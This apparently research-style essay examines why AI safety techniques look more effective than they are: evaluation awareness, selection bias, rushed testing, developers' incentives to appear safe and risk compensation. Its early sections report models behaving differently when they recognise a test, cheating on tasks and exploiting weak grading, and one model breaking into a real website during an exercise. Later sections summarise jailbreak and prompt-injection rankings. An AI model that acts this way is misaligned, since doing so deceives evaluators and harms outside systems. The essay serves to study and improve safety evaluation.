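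Models sometimes mention that they are being tested. In October 2025 Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, and quoted a response in which it told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for that model put the rate of such remarks at 20% early in training and 80% at the end. The rate of recognition may have been higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a later Anthropic model, Mythos, that acted on this recognition without any sign of it in its written reasoning.

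If a model gets better at recognizing tests during safety training, it is hard to tell how much the training achieved. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs before the training and 2% afterwards, an apparent reduction of 80% (*p* = 80%). Suppose also that it recognizes the test in 20% of runs before the training and 80% afterwards, and that it never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. All the misbehaviour then comes from runs in which the model doesn't recognize the test. The rate in those runs is 10/80, or 12.5%, before the training and 2/20, or 10%, afterwards. With real users, who give the model no reason to suspect a test, misbehaviour would therefore fall only from 12.5% to 10%, a reduction of 20% (*a* = 20%).

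If awareness did not change the model's behaviour, the full 80% would be real. The same results could therefore come from a very effective technique or a weak one, and only evidence about how awareness changes behaviour can narrow the range.

When Anthropic suppressed one of a model's internal signals that it was in a test, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had found no egregious misalignment in the same model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence either way without substantial further experiments.

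Anthropic now reports how often its models' awareness of being tested seems to affect their choices. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal state during automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader of the system card can't tell how much to discount the audit.

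An outside experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect may be large for some models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

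Across all such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. A developer who reads this as a threefold improvement in honesty may be overestimating the gain, because Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a loophole, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

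Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on what they did. The near-identical results for Fable 5.1 fit that finding. Recognizing a test and acting on it seem to be separate abilities, so high awareness alone doesn't show that a model is faking good behaviour.

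Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and in 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

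How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to explain the result. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they mistook the warnings for a prompt injection that they were supposed to resist. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

A model may also behave badly because it thinks nothing in a test is real. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI model that was supposed to attack a fictional target in an isolated exercise. But the exercise had internet access, and the target's name matched a real website, which the model broke into, assuming it was still part of the exercise.

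So awareness doesn't always inflate *p*. It is most likely to do so when the model can easily guess which behaviour the testers want, as in many tests of honesty or obedience. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that a model may have a motive to look trustworthy if it infers that its release depends on the result.

More realistic tests help. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models considered the possibility that they were being tested much less often there than in a standard audit. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer that reuses last year's test may therefore see better results partly because the new model is better at recognizing tests.

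### Choosing the technique with the best score

Luck affects every measurement of a safety technique. A developer that tests one technique is about as likely to get a score that is too low as one that is too high. But if it tests several and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to keep one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect their choice to fall short of its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

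Suppose that a developer tries ten techniques and that each really removes 30% of the risk. It measures each with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which means that about two-thirds of the measurements fall between 20% and 40%. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best technique will therefore show

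30 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 45%

on average, although it is no better than the other nine. *a* is 30% and *p* is about 45%. With three techniques the winner would show about 38%. With thirty it would show about 50%, since, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, the exaggeration with thirty options is around two standard errors.

This can change a release decision. If the system has a 3.5% risk without a technique and the developer's deployment threshold is 2%, the technique must remove about 43% of the risk. None of the ten does, since each would leave a risk of 2.45%. A developer that tested only one of them would have about a 10% chance of a score high enough to justify release, but one that tested all ten and went by the best score would have about a 65% chance. Trying more techniques therefore makes a mistaken release much more likely here, although it is normally good practice.

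The exaggeration shrinks when some techniques really are much better than others, because the choice then depends less on luck. With three equally good options, the chosen one's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard errors. When the options' true values are one standard error apart, the average falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are three standard errors apart, the average falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

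AI developers probably meet the less favourable case quite often. They may use noisy tests to compare many versions of the same training method that differ only slightly. Luck probably also raised the winning scores in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which may be one reason their audits found so little difference between middling and top methods.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate before choosing, with the help of Bayes' rule. The developer first states what it would have expected before the test. It might know from experience that techniques of this sort remove 30% of the risk on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both the prior and the errors are normal, the best estimate after the test is

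corrected estimate = prior mean + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (score − prior mean)

where *s* is the spread of true effects and *e* is the standard error of the test. With *s* = 5 and *e* = 10, the fraction in brackets is 25/125, or 0.2. A score of 45% becomes 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 33%, and the developer in the example would not release the system.

The correction depends on a good prior, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear which prior to use. This is a serious difficulty for new safety techniques, which have short track records. A developer that is optimistic about its latest method could choose *s* = 20, which would raise the corrected estimate to 42%. It is simpler to measure the winner again with new tests. In the example, the second score would average 30%, provided that the developer doesn't keep repeating the test until it gets a high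 score.

Selection can also produce too much caution. Techniques that score badly are on average better than they look, and a developer may drop a good one after an unlucky test. A safety team that runs ten audits of equal quality and reports only the worst result will exaggerate the risk.

### Too little time and too few runs

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some outside testers told Axios that they now had far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that testers often have to share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Bigger tests also use more computing power. One testing company was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark, which would have required unpublished software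 flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each.

When testers search for faults, such as a jailbreak or a way round a monitor, a shorter test finds fewer of them, which makes the system look safer. Suppose a team needs ten working days on average to find a serious fault, and its chance of finding the fault stays constant over time. The team would find it 78% of the time in fifteen working days, but only 26% of the time in three.

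A clean report from a shorter test is weaker evidence of safety. If the developer thought before testing that there was a 50% chance of such a fault, three weeks of testing without finding it should lower that to 18%, while three days should lower it only to 43%. The developer becomes overconfident if it treats the two reports alike, which is easy to do if the testers write only that they found no serious problems.

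When testers instead measure a rate, such as the share of attacks that succeed, a smaller sample makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. A technique may look better or worse than it is. But imprecision makes the optimizer's curse worse. With a quarter as many runs, the standard error doubles, and the top-scoring of the ten techniques in the earlier example would show about 61% instead of 45%.

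Small samples also miss rare failures. According to SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases, or about one in 47,000, in which a model had reached real systems. If failures occurred independently at that rate, a developer that did 1,000 runs would have only a 2% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance.

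Real failures are often unevenly spread across scenarios. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, said that the failures its customers had disclosed all came from the same underlying issue in one scenario. A developer could run a very large number of tests in other scenarios and never see the problem, so the number of runs alone is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

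## What developers gain by appearing safe

A developer decides how much to spend on a safety technique, and usually also which tests to run and which results to publish. The technique benefits the developer by making its system less harmful and by making other people more willing to buy, permit, finance or help build the system. The second benefit depends on perceived risk reduction (*p*), so a developer can get much of it from a technique that only looks effective, which creates the incentive for safety-washing.

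### Who has to be convinced

Customers can judge how much a safeguard inconveniences them much better than how well it works, because they notice when a filter blocks a harmless request but not when it prevents an attack on somebody else. Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that running the company's filters includes handling complaints about blocked harmless requests and requests for exemptions.

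Regulators see developers' safety work mostly through documents. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But regulators will struggle to compare the safeguards these frameworks describe. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. Companies also don't always report tests from both before and after they add safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that readers need both, since a model may appear safe only because it isn't yet capable of much harm.

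Investors rely heavily on what a company chooses to disclose. Economists showed in the 1980s that managers time and frame disclosures to their own advantage when outsiders find them hard to check, as *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) recounts. The paper is about companies that exaggerate their use of AI, not their safety, but both claims are equally hard for a shareholder to verify.

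A developer's own staff can see its safety work best. Under the February policy, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance, lets staff report violations anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But most employees probably don't work on safety and have to trust the safety team's summary.

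Outside researchers could tell people more, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, explains that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that the legal protections for security researchers may not cover it. When researchers do report a jailbreak, developers may dispute how serious it is and don't guarantee to act.

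### Effort goes where others can see it

A buyer who can't observe quality has to look for signs of it. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling (1973), a sign is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for a bad seller to produce than for a good one. A written safety framework takes about as much work and money to write whether or not the safeguards behind it work, so readers can't use it to tell good developers from bad ones. A hard test run by an outsider is more informative, because a developer with weak safeguards can't pass it without improving them.

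But even a good test covers only part of what matters. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, of which an employer can measure only some. Suppose a safety team divides its effort between work that improves test results, *t*₁, and work that reduces risk in ways no test detects, *t*₂. It earns *w*₁ and *w*₂ for each unit, and its costs depend only on the total effort:

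payoff = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An hour of either kind of work takes the same effort, so the team spends every hour on whichever is rewarded more. If nobody can observe the second kind, *w*₂ is zero and the team stops doing it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with weak rewards or none, because people will often do some of each task out of interest or pride. For example, they suggested that schoolteachers might neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores.

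Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic without any intent to deceive. To meet the security standard in its policy, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company put too little into the many unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of threats. He adds that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its exact wording and lose sight of its purpose.

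Greenwashing is the same problem in environmental claims. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled it as selective disclosure, in which a company publicizes its environmental successes and keeps quiet about its failures. An AI developer could do the same, without reporting any false figures, by publishing only the tests its model passed.

### When the thorough technique pays

Suppose that a developer can choose between a cheap technique that costs 1 and a thorough one that costs 10. Its audiences believe that the system is safe with probability 0.90 if it uses the cheap technique and 0.95 if it uses the thorough one. Being believed is worth 60. If somebody exposes the cheap technique as ineffective, which happens with probability *q*, the developer loses 100. The thorough technique works, so there is nothing to expose. The expected payoffs are

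thorough: 0.95 × 60 − 10 = 47

cheap: 0.90 × 60 − 1 − 100*q* = 53 − 100*q*

The thorough technique costs 9 more, but the extra belief it produces is worth only 3. It is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding exposure is worth more than 6, which requires *q* to be greater than 6%.

The numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. If audiences were better judges and had a 0.80 probability of believing in the cheap technique, developers would gain equally from either technique even with no risk of exposure. If the thorough technique cost 40, it would be the better choice only if *q* exceeded 36%. Thorough AI safety techniques may be getting more expensive. Anthropic says that it could afford its current safeguards on its own, but that those it once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

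It also matters what exposure costs. The Anh Han and co-authors included the chance of being found out, *p*fo, in a model of an AI race, which Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, later extended. Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions at a cost of *c* or skips them and works *s* times as fast. They divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. If people find out that a developer skipped the precautions, they don't adopt its product, and it earns nothing from the market in that round. Against a careful rival, the payoffs from one round are

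careful: *b*/2 − *c*

careless: (1 − *p*fo) × *sb*/(*s* + 1)

For *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, values that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, the careful developer earns 1 and the careless one earns 2.4 × (1 − *p*fo). The careless developer earns more in that round unless the chance of being found out is above 58%. Against a careless rival, that threshold is 43%.

These thresholds are far above 6%, partly because a careless developer also gains speed and partly because, if exposed, it loses only that round's sales, with no fine or lasting damage. The threshold in the earlier example would rise from 6% to 11% if exposure only cancelled the value of being believed.

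The model also includes a prize for finishing first, which isn't reduced if the winner is found to have been careless. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, a careless developer that beats a careful one earns an average of 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from sales. It would lose less than 2% of its income even if people were certain to discover its carelessness in every round, although it could still lose everything in a disaster. When the race lasts a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.015 per round, so sales matter far more. In this model, reputation therefore gives a developer a strong reason to be careful if it expects to sell products for a long time, but hardly affects one that expects to win soon.

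### Four models under the same attacks

Developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such a comparison shows whether the safeguards improved, but not whether they are good. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization that Gleave leads, published a comparison of four leading models under identical conditions (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

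| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers were already using defences against those attacks. Anyone could find the components of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes. Google and xAI were therefore selling models with much weaker protection than was available, and customers had no common measure that would have shown them the difference.

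That fits the incentive account, but the comparison covers only outcomes, not what either company spent or believed. They may have thought their models were less dangerous, or wanted fewer refusals of harmless requests. And Anthropic and OpenAI built the best safeguards through more than a year of steady investment, most of it before any public ranking could reward them, so they must have had some reason to invest besides looking good in a comparison.

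The result for those two companies also has limits. The $14,200 is an estimate from a search that found nothing, and a skilled attacker could do better than FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that withstanding these attacks doesn't guarantee security. FAR.AI also tests models for many of the developers it might rank, which gives it inside knowledge but also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

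Safety rankings can change with the test, so a developer free to choose its benchmark can often find one on which it leads. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time, but that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of the tasks designed to reveal cheating, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

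Other organizations grade what companies write and disclose. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published the same month, covered a wider range of practices and gave the four companies C+, C, C− and D. Both put the companies in an order consistent with FAR.AI's results a year later, even though a company could improve its grades, and so appear safer, by writing better documents. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the agreement suggests that careful documents and strong safeguards tend to go together. Even the leaders' marks were low, which suggests that none of the four had yet written down a convincing plan.

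By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twenty companies had signed an international agreement to publish a safety framework, but only twelve had published one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

For years, Anthropic's leaders presented its pledge to pause as evidence that the company would withstand commercial pressure, according to a TIME report quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The company gave up the pledge in February 2026. The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. GovAI points out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and that the company failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. Anthropic had earned a reputation from the pledge while the expensive part, an actual pause, was still in the future.

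Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a large laboratory trial left the risk unclear. Without clear evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Governments had also shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards required for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Finally, Anthropic worried about falling behind less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

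Karnofsky gives another reason, which directly affects *p*. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown. That could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. But a strict pledge to stop if a model is dangerous gives a company a reason to avoid reaching that conclusion, which can make its risk assessments less reliable.

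A company that cared only about appearances could more easily have kept the pledge and gone on declaring its models below the threshold. That weakens the case that the pledge was for show, though the episode can be read that way because Anthropic dropped the pledge as the burden of keeping it became clear. Anthropic lost some people's trust by withdrawing it publicly. GovAI, whose first reaction was rather negative, came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. But waiting might have been worse for Anthropic's reputation too. Karnofsky thought the last possible moment for a change could come fairly soon, and that a change then might send a much worse signal to other companies.

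The old policy also produced real safety work. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like it, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. The goal was public and difficult but achievable, and missing it would have been embarrassing. The desire to look safe can therefore lead a company to do real safety work, if others can check whether it has succeeded.

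### Bad faith and honest overconfidence

A developer that sincerely overrates its technique behaves much like one that is pretending. In the exposure example, a developer that believes the cheap technique works will see no chance of exposure, so it will choose that technique, expecting a payoff of 53 rather than 47. If the real chance of exposure is 30%, its expected payoff is only 23.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer meant to mislead them. Volkswagen's diesel fraud, which American regulators exposed in 2015, was unusual because the code itself was evidence of intent. Engineers had written software to detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. An AI technique can do well in tests and badly elsewhere without anyone having planned it. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* calls xAI's claims about its safeguards dubious, partly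 because a model answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. But it also says that xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow, and that they may work within those limits. Internal records could settle some cases, for example by showing that staff had seen a failed test before the company announced a success. Even then, the motives may be mixed, because people readily accept evidence that lets them do what they already wanted to do.

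One objection is that the market and the courts punish false claims, and exposure can certainly hurt a developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did.

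Yet the punished company's safeguards were among the two strongest in FAR.AI's comparison that July, although Anthropic's June fix may have contributed to that result. If thorough techniques also run a risk of exposure, the developer in the example will choose one only when the cheap technique's risk is at least six percentage points higher, and penalties that apply equally to good and bad safeguards don't widen that difference.

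Market pressure also reduces some harms better than others. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agencies bear the cost, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Customers learn about everyday errors from experience, whereas a catastrophe might be the first evidence that a safeguard had failed, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

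Heavier penalties would deter a developer from using a technique it knows is weak. If exposure cost 1,000 instead of 100, the thorough technique would be the better choice whenever *q* exceeded 0.6%. But a sincerely overconfident developer would still put *q* at zero and choose the cheap technique. Penalties may also discourage disclosure. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, stronger pressure from activists who audit companies' claims reduces greenwashing but also leads some companies to reveal less about their environmental performance. If AI developers reacted the same way, they would exaggerate less but also publish fewer test results for outsiders to check.

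## How a developer that overrates a technique responds

A developer that overrates a safety technique may release a system it would otherwise have held back, as in the earlier example with a 2% threshold. It can also make incremental changes, such as training a somewhat stronger model, letting it work longer without supervision, or connecting it to more of a customer's systems. Whether the technique lowers risk then depends on how large these changes are.

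### The condition for harm

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when the response outweighs the technique. A developer chooses a level of capability, *c*, which also stands for autonomy. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

*b* · *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) − *r* · *L* · *c*

The first part is the benefit of capability. Its size depends on *b*, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra capability loses its value. When capability rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about γ per cent. (If γ is 1, the first part becomes *b* times the logarithm of *c*.) The second part is the expected loss from a catastrophe, where *r* is the risk the developer perceives per unit of capability and *L* is the developer's loss if one happens. The model assumes the risk is small and proportional to capability, so doubling capability doubles the risk.

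The developer keeps adding capability until one more unit is worth only as much as the expected loss it brings:

*b* · *c*^(−γ) = *r* · *L*

*c* = (*b* / (*r* · *L*))^(1/γ)

The exponent 1/γ is the capability response, ε. If ε is 0.5, a developer that perceives 1% less risk per unit will raise capability by about 0.5%.

Suppose the developer then adopts a technique that it believes removes a fraction *p* of the risk. It perceives a risk of *r*(1 − *p*) per unit, so it multiplies its capability by (1 − *p*)^(−ε). The technique really multiplies the risk per unit by 1 − *a*. Together, the two effects give

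risk after / risk before = (1 − *a*) · (1 − *p*)^(−ε)

and the risk rises when

*a* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^ε

Neither *b* nor *L* appears in these formulas. A developer that ignores most of the harm to other people takes more risk to begin with, but in this model it responds to a new technique in the same proportion as a more responsible one.

With ε = 0.5 and *p* = 50%, the developer raises capability by 41%. If the technique removes half the risk, total risk becomes 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71 of what it was, a fall of 29%, because the added capability offsets only part of the safety gain. If the technique removes only 20%, total risk becomes 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 times what it was, a rise of 13%. Total risk stays the same if the technique removes 29%.

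A developer that knew the technique removed only 20% would have raised capability by 12%, and risk would have fallen by 11% instead of rising by 13%.

The table gives the break-even point, the share of risk that a technique must actually remove to avoid raising total risk. This share depends on how effective the developer believes the technique is and on how the developer responds to that belief.

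| Capability response (ε) | Developer believes it removes 20% | Believes 50% | Believes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 65% | 97% |

When ε is 1, the developer always builds up to the same perceived risk, so any overrating of the technique raises the actual risk. Suppose the limit is 2% and a technique seems to remove 50% of the risk. The developer then builds a system that would carry a 4% risk without the technique. If the technique really removes only 20% of that, the actual risk is 3.2%.

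When ε is above 1, even a correctly judged technique increases risk. For example, if ε is 1.5 and everyone correctly believes that a technique removes half the risk, the developer increases capability so much that risk rises by 41%. This requires extra capability to keep most of its value as the system improves, which might be true of a model that is about to become able to replace whole teams of employees.

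When ε is low, a technique can work much less well than it seems to and still do more good than harm. If ε is 0.1, a technique that seems to remove half the risk needs to remove only 7% of it to be a net benefit.

Exaggeration is also more dangerous when a technique seems to remove nearly all of the risk, because the developer's response grows very quickly as the perceived risk approaches zero. At ε = 0.5, a technique that appears to remove 20% of the risk breaks even when slightly more than half of that reduction is real. For a technique that appears to remove 90%, about three-quarters of the reduction must be real to break even.

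The developer also gets a more capable system, so a rise in risk isn't necessarily a bad outcome. In the example where risk rises by 13%, the developer is still better off by its own standards than it was without the technique. But if the developer receives the whole benefit of the extra capability, society is worse off when the total harm from a catastrophe, including the harm to the developer, would be more than about 2.2 times the harm to the developer alone. If other people gain as much from the extra capability as the developer does, that threshold doubles to about 4.5.

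### When developers have little room to respond

A developer can add capability only to the extent that it can build a stronger system. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive model of competition between AI companies with the political scientist Robert Trager, calls the level at which further gains become prohibitively costly the performance boundary. A developer already at this boundary can add little capability. If the developer in the example could raise capability by only 10%, a technique that removed 20% of the risk would lower total risk by 12%, however much the developer overrated it.

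Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may do the most good at the least careful companies, provided that those companies use them. A company that cares little about safety probably already builds the most capable system it can, so a safety improvement makes that system safer and changes little else. A somewhat careful company has been holding back, and has room to take more risk when its systems seem safer. The group adds that safety work may also help researchers develop technologies that make more capable systems possible, in which case even a company already building the most capable system it can would respond to some extent.

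The group thinks an improvement is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice, partly because it would have to work at every level of capability to do so. The formula above makes the same assumption, because *a* stays the same when the developer builds a stronger system.

Dropping that assumption helps only if the developer knows that the technique weakens. Suppose a technique removes 50% of the risk from the current system, and the developer measures this correctly. If the technique removes only 20% from the stronger system the developer builds next, the result is the same 13% rise as before.

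The formula may also understate the danger if risk grows faster than capability. Suppose risk grows with the square of capability and γ is still 2. The developer in the example then raises capability by only 26%, because it sees that extra capability is more dangerous, but risk rises by 27% instead of 13%.

### What studies of road users can measure

Researchers have studied such responses mostly in road safety, where accidents are common enough to count. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, organized the results with a simple equation:

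actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change

The expected change is what engineers would predict assuming nobody changes their behavior. If *f* is 0, their prediction was right. If *f* is between −1 and 0, changes in behavior have offset part of the benefit, and at −1 they have offset all of it. Below −1, the measure has made things worse. A positive *f* means people became more careful.

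In the model above, *f* is roughly −ε × *p*/*a* for small changes. Measuring *f* alone therefore doesn't show whether people responded strongly to a safety measure they understood or weakly to one they overrated.

Painted pedestrian crossings are a good example. In a study that Evans describes, Herms (1972) compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians at the painted crossings and 31 at the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even allowing for this, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers correspondingly more careful.

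If paint does nothing to stop a car (*a* = 0), the formula can produce a doubling in several ways. For example, pedestrians might believe that the paint removes 75% of the risk and have an ε of 0.5, or believe that it removes 50% and have an ε of 1. The crossings weren't chosen for painting at random, so the painted and unpainted ones may also have differed in other ways. Evans avoids the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause, and researchers have usually observed only a result.

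A driving experiment by Evans and Herman (1976) came closer to isolating the response. Drivers waited at the junction of two private roads and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters switched the drivers' car between normal and restricted acceleration, and let them practise with each. With normal acceleration, the drivers needed 0.50 seconds less for the same margin of safety, and they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three-quarters of the gain, although practice had shown them what the car could do. This suggests that people can respond strongly even when they aren't badly mistaken about the benefit, but it doesn't give a value of ε, because seconds don't translate directly into risk.

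People also take more care when they think a danger has increased. Road deaths fell substantially when Sweden and Iceland changed from driving on the left to driving on the right, although experts had expected more accidents. Similarly, a developer that underrates its technique will be more cautious than it needs to be. If a technique removes 50% of the risk and the developer believes it removes only 20%, risk falls by 44% at ε = 0.5, compared with 29% if the developer judges the technique correctly.

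### Child-resistant caps and the lulling effect

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined poisonings among children under five before and after the change and published the results in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found no significant shift in the trend for aspirin. Poisonings from analgesics (painkillers) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, according to his conclusion, which Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* quotes. Higher sales explained part of the rise. But Viscusi attributed 47% of it to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972, and estimated that the rule had led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year. (The blog wrongly calls these deaths.)

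Viscusi thought the caps had lulled parents into taking less care. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others may have left bottles within reach because they thought the caps were childproof. He also thought that parents don't choose a separate level of care for each bottle, so a cap on the aspirin could make them less careful with products that had no cap. He considered it possible but unlikely that fully rational decisions had produced such a large effect. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he again found that poisonings had not fallen for products with caps and had risen for related products without them.

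The spillover from one hazard to another matters for AI because many safeguards cover only one kind of harm. Suppose biological weapons account for 40% of a model's catastrophic risk and a filter removes 90% of that part, or 36% of the whole. If the developer comes to think its model is 90% safer in general, and ε is 0.5, it will more than triple the model's capability and double the total risk.

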